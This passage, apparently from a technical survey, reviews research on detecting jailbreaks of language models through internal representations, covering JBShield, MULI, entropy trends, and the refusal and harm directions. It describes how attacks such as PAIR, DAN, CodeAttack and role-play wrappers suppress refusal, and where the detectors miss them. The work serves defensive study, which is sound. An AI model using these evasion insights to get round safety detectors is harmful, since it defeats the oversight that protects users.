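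Unreadable words don't prove that a direction has failed either. Yang and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on Llama-3.1-8B that was more than 91% accurate, yet its two highest-scoring tokens were "en" and "kommen". They also found vectors that gave swear words only after they reversed the sign. Such a vector makes swearing less likely, so the swear words are at the bottom of its list. Puzzler's direction could therefore still be useful for detection despite the fragments, and its lowest-scoring tokens would be worth printing too.

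"Toxicity" in both papers means offensive language. Yang and colleagues could replace their probe with a vector built from ten words, by averaging the embeddings of five swear words and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". In Llama-3.1-8B, using the probe to adjust the neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, and the ten-word vector lowered it to 0.318 at the same settings. A list of rude words would help far less with detecting harmful requests, because someone can ask politely for instructions to make a nerve agent, while a novelist can ask for a page of swearing. Despite its name, JBShield's toxicity direction is about harmful requests like the one for a nerve agent.

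### Detecting toxicity from the first word of the reply

If harmful prompts make a refusal more likely, a detector can use the model's scores for the first word of its reply. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) first sampled 100 replies to each prompt and counted the refusals. Toxic prompts drew more refusals, even when the model usually answered them. Sampling 100 replies per prompt is far too slow for real use, so they also tried the score of a single opening token such as "Sorry" or "Cannot". Both approaches were right roughly 80% of the time on a small balanced test.

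Their final detector, MULI, uses the scores of every possible first token:

$$s(x) = w \cdot f(\ell(x)) + b$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the list of scores, and $f$ converts each one to log-odds and standardises it. Training penalises large weights in a way that pushes most of them towards zero. A simpler version used the raw scores and performed about as well. That version is a linear probe on the last layer, because

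$$w \cdot (W_U h) = (W_U^{\top} w) \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the normalised final hidden state. Going through the vocabulary adds no information that the hidden state lacked, though it does make the weights easier to inspect. In the fully trained detector, "Unable" and "Cannot" were among the strongest signs of toxicity, while "Sorry" had a weight close to zero.

Hu and colleagues tested MULI with Llama2-7B on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts whose toxic examples range from sexual content to jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts, compared with 5.3% for the guard model Llama Guard and 6.1% for OpenAI's moderation service. But the test set has 4,721 benign prompts, so that rate allows only four or five false alarms, and a few borderline prompts determine the result. On a second dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, MULI caught 66.9% of toxic prompts at the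 same false positive rate when trained on that dataset and 31.3% when trained on ToxicChat.

MULI's errors again show the difference between offensive and harmful prompts. One of the benign prompts it scored as most toxic was "Tell me something risque". One of the toxic prompts it scored lowest asked for "the best version of Walter whites recipe", an allusion to the methamphetamine cook in *Breaking Bad*.

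Hu and colleagues found that MULI worked better on models that were more resistant to jailbreaks, and they expect it to work poorly on models without safety training. But a version built on GPT-2, which has no refusal training, still caught 83% of toxic prompts at a 10% false positive rate. The detector must therefore rely partly on something other than a suppressed refusal, most likely the topic of the prompt.

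In later work, *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) detects refusals and other boilerplate replies from the first token, without a hand-made list of refusal words. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) uses earlier layers. Its detector scored an F1 of 0.749 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.604 for GPT-4 and 0.517 for Llama Guard. It caught 96% of the toxic prompts, but about four in ten of the prompts it flagged were not toxic.

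First-word methods probably work less well on current models than on models from 2024. A model trained on safe completions may begin a partly helpful answer where an older model would have apologised. A reasoning model's first token usually begins its reasoning rather than its reply.

### Entropy along the prompt

Detectors can also use the logit lens without looking at particular words. In an early example, Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia-12B multiple-choice questions and added a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer and looked for unusual patterns. On five of nine tasks, this method separated normal from manipulated prompts almost perfectly. But a simpler method, which measured how far a middle-layer hidden state was from normal ones, did equally well on those five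 tasks, better on two of the others and worse on one.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measure how uncertain the lens's predictions are. At layer $l$ and token position $t$, the entropy is

$$H_t^{l} = -\sum_{v} p_t^{l}(v)\,\log p_t^{l}(v)$$

where $p_t^{l}(v)$ is the probability that the lens gives to token $v$ as the next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Their hypothesis is that a harmful prompt changes the model's uncertainty steadily as the text unfolds, so they look for a trend from the first token to the last. They compute the trend separately at eight layers and compare the results.

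Kendall's $\tau$ and monotonicity are two of the trend scores. Suppose the entropies along a short prompt are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3. Kendall's $\tau$ compares every pair of positions, subtracts the number of falls from the number of rises, and divides by the number of pairs. Here one pair rises and five fall, so $\tau = (1-5)/6 = -0.67$. Monotonicity compares only neighbouring tokens. If falling entropy is the sign of harm, monotonicity is the fraction of steps that go down, which is $2/3 = 0.67$.

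Nikolenko and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B on harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and benign ones from UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. About 69% of the way through the layers, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen, and 0.759 for Gemma. Kendall's $\tau$ varied less across the models, with AUROCs of 0.798 for Llama, 0.752 for Qwen and 0.796 for Gemma. Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but with rising entropy in Gemma, which makes the trend hard to explain simply.

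These harmful sets consist of undisguised requests, although the paper's subtitle refers to detecting jailbreaks. The Llama and Gemma versions are base models, without the training that teaches a chat model to refuse. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer, and they present the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

One test replaced the ordinary benign prompts with those from JailbreakBench, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma, all worse than guessing. With Llama and StrongREJECT it was 0.090, so a harmless prompt scored as more harmful than a harmful one about nine times in ten. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is composed rather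 than whether it is harmful.

Prompt length may be part of the explanation. Benchmark requests are often a single sentence, while ordinary chat prompts vary much more in length. In Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing. Longer prompts have more positions where a high value could occur. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy and leave a comparison with simple length-based detectors to future work.

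Their claim that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers also depends on which score is used. In Llama, Kendall's $\tau$ rises from about 0.60 at layer 4 to 0.84 at layer 26, then falls to 0.72 at the last layer, but monotonicity is already 0.931 by layer 4 and stays near that level through layer 26.

The missing normalisation matters more here than it did for JBShield's words. Nikolenko and colleagues' formula for the lens multiplies the raw hidden state by the output matrix, so a longer hidden state produces a more confident prediction than a shorter one pointing the same way. For example, scores of 2 for "Sure" and 0 for "Sorry" give an entropy of 0.37. Doubling the hidden state doubles both scores and cuts the entropy to 0.09. A trend in entropy could therefore partly reflect a trend in the length of the hidden states. Repeating the test with normalised states would show whether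 it does. Nikolenko and colleagues suggest trying a tuned lens.

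## What a jailbreak changes inside the model

When a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request in disguise, some difference in its hidden states must explain the change. Researchers have two main accounts of this difference. In the override account, the hidden states still represent the request as harmful, but another signal outweighs the harm signal. In the distortion account, the disguise weakens the harm signal itself and makes the hidden states more like those of harmless prompts.

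The accounts imply different results for a detector. In the earlier example, benign prompts sit at $(1, 0)$ and plain harmful ones at $(1, 2)$, so the second number measures harm. Jailbreaks might sit at $(3, 1.5)$ under override and at $(3, 0.2)$ under distortion, so a detector that flags any harm value above 1 would catch them only under override. But if researchers fit a new direction to the jailbreaks, it will separate them from benign prompts in both cases, because the first number differs too. A better way to tell the accounts apart is to fit a direction to plain harmful prompts and apply it unchanged to jailbreaks.

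### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers took the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions, and used it to find a single direction that controlled whether the model refused. Erasing this direction made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because they could be "potentially harmful". This is causal evidence, since the researchers changed only the hidden states and the replies changed as a result.

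The experiment doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" after its effect, and they say it could equally represent "harm" or "danger". Later researchers often treated it as a measure of harm anyway.

Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak, a suffix optimised against Qwen 1.8B. When they added it to 128 harmful instructions, the model's activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts. Random suffixes of the same length left it high. They traced part of the drop to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The heads that normally contribute most to this activation shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This part of the study is correlational and covers one suffix in one small model.

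### The override account

Zhang and colleagues argue that jailbreak prompts activate the toxicity direction much as plain harmful prompts do, and that the jailbreak direction then overrides it. Their main evidence is the words from the logit lens, but those words come from a separate toxicity direction for each attack, so they can't show whether jailbreaks still score highly on the direction taken from plain harmful prompts.

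JBShield's detection results are better evidence. The detector derives its toxicity direction and threshold from plain harmful and benign prompts, and it flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if it exceeds both that threshold and another for the jailbreak direction. It could not average an F1 of 0.94 if most jailbreaks fell below the toxicity threshold. But they might exceed it for reasons other than harm, since the direction also reflects whatever else distinguishes the harmful datasets from Alpaca. Zhang and colleagues' defence does intervene on the model, strengthening the toxicity direction and weakening the jailbreak direction. This can show that the two directions influence refusal, but not that jailbreaks succeed by moving the model's hidden states along them.

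In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues describe a "recognition–enforcement gap" in which the middle layers distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, but the later layers don't reliably turn that distinction into a refusal. They trained a small neural-network probe at each layer of Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then altered harmful prompts in 16 ways, such as labelling the content as fictional, adding a role-play or inserting an unrelated sentence about flowers. Alterations that changed the context of the request reduced refusals by 41% but middle-layer probe performance by only 6%.

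The probes behind that large gap may not be measuring harm. The harmful training prompts were 1,000 descriptions of sexual images, and the benign ones were 1,000 cheerful sentences about home life. In Qwen3-4B, probes could separate the two groups well after a single layer, which suggests that vocabulary was enough to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues also tested a detector that combines several layers on a mix of toxic and neutral texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it flagged more than 90% of the neutral texts. A detector that flags almost anything unlike a home scene will still flag a harmful prompt after someone puts it in a fictional story.

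The signal also faded in some layers. In Qwen3-4B, probes on the early layers detected most prompts that began with a claim to be fictional, while probes on the final layers missed most of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between original and disguised prompts held steady through the middle layers, then fell below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28 for attacks that changed the context. Liu and colleagues interpret this drop as the late layers overriding the refusal. The drop may have nothing to do with safety, though, because the last layers prepare the next word, and a detective story begins differently from a refusal. All of this evidence is correlational, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the features their probes detect.

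### The distortion account

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), also from USENIX Security 2026, argues for distortion. An earlier version, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), gives results for seven attacks on five models (Llama-2 and Vicuna at two sizes each, and Llama-3-8B). The researchers matched harmful prompts with harmless versions written by GPT-4, so that "how to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". This removes much of the difference in topic that random pairing leaves. They trained three kinds of probe on the last token's hidden state and applied them, unchanged, to successful jailbreaks.

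In Llama-2-7B, the probes were close to 99% accurate on ordinary prompts from about layer 10 onwards. In earlier layers, where they were less reliable, they classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten or so layers, they classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful but still classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe. DeepInception nests the request in several levels of fiction, while ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon present it as a routine task or as code. The results therefore support distortion for these three attacks but not for AutoDAN or PAIR.

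He and colleagues next looked for the components responsible. For each attention head, they measured how far its output favoured a refusal over compliance. In Llama-2-7B, the score was

$$r = w_{\text{Sorry}} \cdot a - w_{\text{Sure}} \cdot a$$

where $a$ is the head's output and each $w$ is that token's row in the output matrix. One head in layer 21 contributed most to refusals, and one in layer 26 contributed most to compliance. The table gives their activity in Llama-2-7B, scaled so that the compliance head scores 1 on safe prompts and the refusal head scores 1 on harmful ones.

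| Prompts | Compliance head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks in general amplify compliance and suppress refusal. DeepInception fits this well, and its prompts look almost exactly like safe ones. But GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head fully active while the compliance head rises to nearly its normal level for a safe prompt, which is much closer to overriding refusal than suppressing it. The GCG result also differs from what Arditi and colleagues found for the suffix they studied, although a single head in one model cannot be compared directly with the whole refusal direction in another.

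AutoDAN barely activates the compliance head. One explanation is that some jailbreaks get a refusal first and an answer afterwards. In an AutoDAN example from He et al., the model begins by declining and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. The hidden state at the end of the prompt can therefore predict the first word of the reply correctly but the rest poorly.

Across the five models, the correlation between how safe a jailbreak scored on the probe and how far it shifted the two heads ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation was likely anyway, because the heads' outputs are among the terms that add up to the later hidden states, and the researchers chose the heads using words from the probe's direction. They did not switch off or alter the heads, so they cannot say whether the shift caused the models to comply.

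What He and colleagues call the model's perception of harm may be largely its tendency to refuse. Under the logit lens, two of the three probes had directions with "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" at the other.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the accounts. They took a harm direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the full input, after noticing that chat models refuse much less often without the formatting markers between those two points. This suggested that refusal forms at the markers. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

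Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so that test can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

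The result for the harm direction is convincing, because a vector that merely triggered refusals would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is more ambiguous. "No" is the correct answer about the cake, but a refusal direction might also make that word more likely. When the request was for a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether this counted as refusing, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may elicit words of refusal without representing a decision to decline.

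They tested optimised suffixes, persuasive rewrites and prompt templates, and found that some of these jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal mostly intact. On persuasive prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. So the harm signal survived in most of these prompts, but not all. Unlike the cake experiment, these measurements are correlational.

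A jailbreak might leave the harm signal intact at the end of the instruction but lower the refusal signal at the end of the input. Researchers who measure at the end of the instruction would then find that the model still represents the harm, while those who measure at the end of the input and mislabel the refusal signal as harm would conclude that the harm signal has faded. This could explain part of the distortion He and colleagues found, since they used the last token and their directions decoded to refusals. It can't explain the whole disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also used the last token but concluded that the harm signal survives.

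### Following the signal through a role-play

The last token of a jailbreak's instruction is often part of the text that disguises the request, rather than the request itself. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, avoid this problem by averaging over the request's tokens. They wrote four role-play wrappers, each with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested them on requests from two safety benchmarks in three model families. For every harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, and put both in the same wrapper.

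Their measure compares the harmful-minus-benign difference inside the wrapper, $\delta$, with the same difference for plain requests, $r$:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

A value of 1 means the wrapper leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along it. If the plain difference is $(0, 2)$, a wrapped difference of $(0.3, 1.8)$ gives $\rho = 3.6/4 = 0.9$, and a wrapped difference of $(1, 0.5)$ gives $\rho = 1/4 = 0.25$.

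Chowdhury and colleagues computed this difference at the request and again at the markers that open the model's reply. When a role-play succeeded, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the reply, more than it did in role-plays the model still refused. Zhao and colleagues' work would suggest this pattern, but Chowdhury and colleagues used matched prompts and looked more closely at what the wrapper does.

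Part of the result was guaranteed, though, because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the closing instructions in each wrapper could not have weakened the signal at the request. The measure also compares averages over groups of matched prompts, but a detector has to classify a single prompt without a harmless version to compare it with.

The strongest part of the study is its interventions. The researchers ran the same request with and without one component of the jailbreak wrapper, such as the scenario. They copied the hidden states at the start of the reply from one run into the other, leaving the prompt unchanged. They also tried adding the average difference between the two runs. Reversing selected changes in this way restored refusals, and they tested their chosen settings on held-out requests. Copying states from the same request is more specific than adding a general refusal direction,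 which can make a model refuse almost anything. Each component's effect also depended on the others, and one that did little alone could matter a good deal in combination.

These experiments are good causal evidence that role-play works at least partly by changing the model's internal state at the start of its reply. They don't establish that a separate "compliance" signal overpowers an intact harm signal at that point, because the harm-related difference may already be weaker by then.

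### Whether the attack matters

Chua and colleagues compared attacks using the same set of measurements. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and derived their directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They measured harm and refusal at the same positions that Zhao and colleagues used. The results below are for successful attacks at layer 27 of Llama.

| Attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply |
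|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Stays active | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Suppressed | Stays active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN fits the override account, which predicts that the harm signal survives, and it agrees with the role-play experiments. CodeAttack fits the distortion account, and He and colleagues likewise found that their probes classified a code-based attack as safe. PAIR is unusual because the model complies even though its refusal signal is active. This helps explain why He and colleagues found that PAIR prompts looked harmful in late layers and left the refusal head fully active. Both findings would follow if their probe was detecting refusal rather than harm. Detecting refusal could also explain the words "caution" and "warning" in JBShield's toxicity direction for PAIR.

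The type of attack doesn't fully determine whether the harm signal survives. Persuasive rewriting left a usable harm signal in most of the Qwen2 prompts that Zhao and colleagues tested, whereas PAIR's rewriting suppressed it in Llama-3.1-8B. The models, prompts and layers all differed, and the layer alone can change the result. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 of Llama and separate only in later layers. The two signals can't be told apart at a layer where they point the same way, even in a study that uses the right tokens.

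These comparisons are correlational. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned the models so that harmful content would activate both directions together, which cut the average success rate of four attacks by more than three quarters in each model. But the training also included examples of explicit refusals, so we can't tell whether the link between harm and refusal caused the improvement.

A third possibility is that jailbreaks occupy their own region of the model's hidden states. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. The jailbreak prompts had the same harmful intent as the prompts the model refused, but their hidden states were distinct from those of both refused and benign prompts. This evidence, from principal component analysis and linear probes, is again correlational.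 If text models behave the same way, a detector trained on jailbreak examples could catch attacks that a harm direction misses, as long as new attacks fall in the same region.

A detector could also keep measuring after the reply begins. Chua and colleagues extracted new harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies and found that the harm signal came back, even for attacks that had suppressed it in the prompt. It returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and moderately for CodeAttack. They plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so a detector that checks a fixed position would probably measure a weaker signal. The detector also couldn't act until the model had begun its answer.

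An attack like CodeAttack is the hardest case for a detector that examines only the prompt. JBShield flags a prompt only when both the toxicity and jailbreak directions are active, so it misses any prompt whose toxicity score falls below the threshold, however strongly that prompt activates the jailbreak direction.

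## Flagging a jailbreak when both directions are active

JBShield's detector tests each prompt against the toxicity direction and the jailbreak direction separately, and flags it as a jailbreak only if both tests are positive. The detector uses hidden states that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

### Two cosines and two thresholds

Zhang and colleagues first compute two averages, which they call anchors. The benign anchor $\bar e_b$ is the average hidden state of the 30 benign calibration prompts at the toxicity layer, and the harmful anchor $\bar e_h$ is the average for the 30 harmful ones at the jailbreak layer. When a new prompt $x$ arrives, the detector subtracts each anchor from the prompt's hidden state at the same layer:

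$$d_t = e^{l_t}(x) - \bar e_b, \qquad d_j = e^{l_j}(x) - \bar e_h$$

It then applies SVD to each difference, treated as a matrix with a single row. This sounds more elaborate than it is. The decomposition of a one-row matrix is

$$d^{\top} = 1 \cdot \lVert d \rVert \cdot \frac{d^{\top}}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where the middle term is the only singular value and the last is the singular vector. SVD has simply rescaled the row to length 1. Comparing the result with a stored direction therefore gives a plain cosine:

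$$s_t = \frac{d_t \cdot v_t}{\lVert d_t \rVert}, \qquad s_j = \frac{d_j \cdot v_j}{\lVert d_j \rVert}$$

Here $v_t$ is the toxicity direction and $v_j$ is the jailbreak direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) writes the scores this way and leaves out the SVD. This version is also safer, because SVD could reverse the row's sign and turn a score of 0.6 into −0.6.

In the two-dimensional example, the benign anchor is $(1, 0)$, the harmful anchor is $(1, 2)$, and the toxicity and jailbreak directions are $(0, 1)$ and about $(0.97, -0.24)$. Suppose both directions come from the same layer and the thresholds are 0.5 for toxicity and 0.9 for jailbreaking. A jailbreak at $(2.8, 1.4)$ differs from the benign anchor by $(1.8, 1.4)$, which gives a toxicity score of 0.61. It differs from the harmful anchor by $(1.8, -0.6)$, which gives a jailbreak score of 0.997. Both scores exceed their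 thresholds, so the detector flags the prompt. A plain harmful prompt at $(1.1, 1.9)$ has a toxicity score of 0.999 but a jailbreak score of only 0.86, so the detector does not flag it, and refusing it is left to the model.

Cosine ignores length, so that second prompt came close to the jailbreak threshold even though it was only 0.14 away from the harmful anchor, compared with 1.90 for the jailbreak. A plain harmful prompt at $(1.1, 1.95)$ is even nearer to the anchor, but it scores 0.98 and would count as a jailbreak. This error is less likely with real hidden states, because a small random deviation in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. A small systematic deviation, such as one caused by phrasing that jailbreaks happen to share, could still score highly.

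Scoring by cosine can also hide harm. A jailbreak at $(5, 1.5)$ is as far along the toxicity axis as the average jailbreak at $(3, 1.5)$, but its disguise moves it twice as far sideways. Its toxicity score is therefore 0.35 instead of 0.60, so the detector misses it. The projection onto the toxicity direction would be 1.5 for both.

To set the thresholds, Zhang and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic that William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

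$$J(T) = \text{TPR}(T) - \text{FPR}(T)$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of positive examples that score at least $T$, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of negative examples that do. The threshold is the $T$ that makes $J$ largest. Suppose five harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign ones score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A threshold of 0.6 flags four harmful prompts and no benign ones, so $J = 0.8$. Lowering it to 0.3 flags all five harmful prompts but also two benign ones, so $J$ falls to 0.6. The toxicity threshold uses harmful prompts as positives and benign prompts as negatives. The jailbreak threshold uses jailbreaks as positives and plain harmful prompts as negatives.

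Youden's J gives equal weight to missing 1% of attacks and flagging 1% of benign prompts, which is an odd weighting for a service whose users are mostly harmless. With 30 benign prompts, the estimated false positive rate can also change only in steps of 3.3 percentage points. JBShield computes the thresholds from the same prompts that produced the directions, so the harmful calibration prompts will tend to score higher, and the benign ones lower, than new prompts of the same kind. This will make the two groups look further apart than they are.

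### Results on nine attacks

Across nine attacks and five models, Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.95 and F1 of 0.94. The table shows the range across the five models for each attack, along with the accuracy of Llama Guard, the best of the five existing detectors they tried.

| Attack | JBShield accuracy | JBShield F1 | Llama Guard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 0.82–0.99 | 0.83–0.98 | 0.41–0.68 |
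| GCG | 0.82–0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.32–0.78 |
| SAA | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.63–0.85 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.38–0.77 |
| PAIR | 0.77–0.98 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.53–0.76 |
| DrAttack | 0.82–0.99 | 0.80–0.99 | 0.57–0.85 |
| Puzzler | 0.81–1.00 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.49–0.77 |
| Zulu | 0.91–0.99 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Base64 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.35–0.58 |

Detection accuracy is lowest for PAIR attacks on Llama3-8B, at 0.77. For handwritten prompts (IJP), it is between 0.82 and 0.84 on three of the five models. Both attacks are fluent and lack the strange suffixes or encodings that make some other attacks easy to recognise. Llama2-7B has the lowest average accuracy of the five models, at about 0.90.

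It is unclear what "accuracy" means here. For PAIR on Llama3-8B, the reported accuracy is 0.77 and the F1 is 0.86, but an overall accuracy of 0.77 on a balanced test allows an F1 of at most 0.81. The 0.77 could instead be the share of jailbreaks caught, but that definition doesn't fit one of the calibration experiments, in which PAIR on Mistral-7B had an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18. A detector that caught 55% of jailbreaks in a balanced test would have an F1 of at least 0.43, even if it flagged every benign prompt.

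The ambiguity matters because Zhang and colleagues don't report false positive rates for these tests, and the rates implied by their results depend on what accuracy means. For DrAttack on Mistral-7B, they report an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.80. If accuracy means the share of jailbreaks caught, the detector flagged about 23% of benign prompts. If it means the share of all prompts classified correctly, the detector flagged about 8%. For PAIR on the same model, the rates are about 11% and 30%, respectively. The benign prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so even the lower rates are high.

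The other four detectors did worse than Llama Guard on average, though some did well on particular attacks. A perplexity filter, which flags text that another language model finds improbable, had an accuracy of 0.95 on Zulu prompts but nearly zero on most other attacks. GradSafe, which compares gradients instead of hidden states, scored 0.97 on GCG with Llama2-7B but zero on SAA, DrAttack, Zulu and Base64. Asking the model whether its own output was harmful failed almost completely on both Vicuna models.

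Llama Guard's figures probably understate how well it recognises harmful prompts. Its accuracy on IJP was 0.68 with Mistral-7B and 0.41 with Llama2-7B, although both models received prompts from the same collection. If Llama Guard had classified only the prompts, its accuracy should have been nearly the same for both models. Its input probably included the replies too, so it may have classified exchanges as safe when Llama2-7B refused.

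JBShield was also calibrated on 30 examples of each attack before the test, an advantage none of the five baselines had. A logistic regression trained on the same calibration prompts would have been a more informative baseline. The closest method Zhang and colleagues tried compared each prompt's hidden state directly with the benign and harmful averages, and its average F1 was 0.62. That result shows that using directions helps, but this simpler method also had no jailbreak examples to learn from.

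The main test contains only jailbreaks and benign prompts. The toxicity direction alone might separate these two groups nearly as well as both directions together, so without plain harmful prompts, the test can't show how much the jailbreak direction adds.

Zhang and colleagues also collected 100 in-the-wild prompts that had succeeded against all five models, to test the detector on jailbreaks that were not specific to one model. They used 30 for calibration and 70 for testing. Accuracy was 0.88 for Mistral-7B, 0.87 for Vicuna-7B, 0.86 for Llama3-8B, 0.84 for Llama2-7B and 0.79 for Vicuna-13B. With 70 test prompts, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points, but Vicuna-13B's accuracy is still far below its 0.99 on the main IJP test.

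### Calibrating on each attack

The jailbreak layer and threshold, like the jailbreak direction, are specific to one attack. Derya and Sunar point out that using them therefore assumes the defender knows which kind of attack a prompt contains. A company could instead run all nine versions of the detector, one for each attack, and flag a prompt if any version does. The extra computation would be trivial, but there would be more false alarms. If each version flagged 2% of benign prompts, the combination could flag up to 18%, depending on how much the errors overlapped. Using the same toxicity test in every version would limit the false alarms, because no version could flag a benign prompt that the test didn't classify as toxic.

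Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, list JBShield among the detectors that need jailbreak examples. Their own detector, MTK, works without them by comparing a prompt with a bank of known benign and harmful prompts. They tested it mainly against other detectors that don't need jailbreak examples.

An experiment on MTK suggests how much such examples can help. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks and reset the threshold to a 5% false positive rate. On Llama3-8B, the share of SAA attacks MTK caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while replacing the same number with ordinary harmful prompts made no difference. But the average detection rate for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.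 On Mistral-7B, that average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and SAA detection also got worse. JBShield works differently, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they show that a detector's success on one attack can depend almost entirely on having examples of that attack, and that improving detection of one attack can worsen detection of others.

JBShield's high SAA scores may have a simpler explanation. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the SAA prompts released with MTK all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. The file containing these prompts indexes them by 520 requests from AdvBench and 330 from Hex-PHI, the same mix as JBShield's harmful prompts. If JBShield and MTK share this data, JBShield's calibration and test prompts for SAA are near-duplicates.

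Zhang and colleagues tested on Mistral-7B whether calibration on one attack works for another. In most combinations, accuracy stayed above 0.84 and F1 above 0.86. For AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64 prompts, both measures exceeded 0.90 whichever attack supplied the calibration examples. These results are encouraging for detection, but they are odd if each direction represents its own attack, because a role-play and a Zulu translation have little in common. The directions may share a component that separates short, blunt requests from almost anything else.

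Puzzler was the exception, with accuracy around 0.75 and F1 below 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to false positives. An F1 that low is impossible on a balanced test with an accuracy of 0.75, under either definition of accuracy, so the test must have contained many more benign prompts than the 20 Puzzler prompts left after calibration. A modest false positive rate could then have lowered F1 sharply. The experiment on calibration size also includes a score for 50 calibration examples, but the attack has only 50 prompts in total, leaving none for a separate test. Both the perfect and the very poor scores for Puzzler are therefore weak evidence.

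### False alarms on harmless prompts

JBShield rarely flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues ran it on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a collection of such prompts that models tend to refuse, and it flagged 6% on Mistral-7B, 4% on Vicuna-7B and none on the other three models. They don't state which attack they used for calibration. The choice may have mattered, because these rates are lower than the ones implied for ordinary Alpaca prompts in the weakest Mistral-7B tests.

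Harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts are a harder test, because only the toxicity direction should separate them from real attacks. Zhang and colleagues replaced the malicious request in each of 850 AutoDAN prompts with a benign one. The table shows how often the detector flagged these modified prompts, alongside its accuracy on the original AutoDAN prompts.

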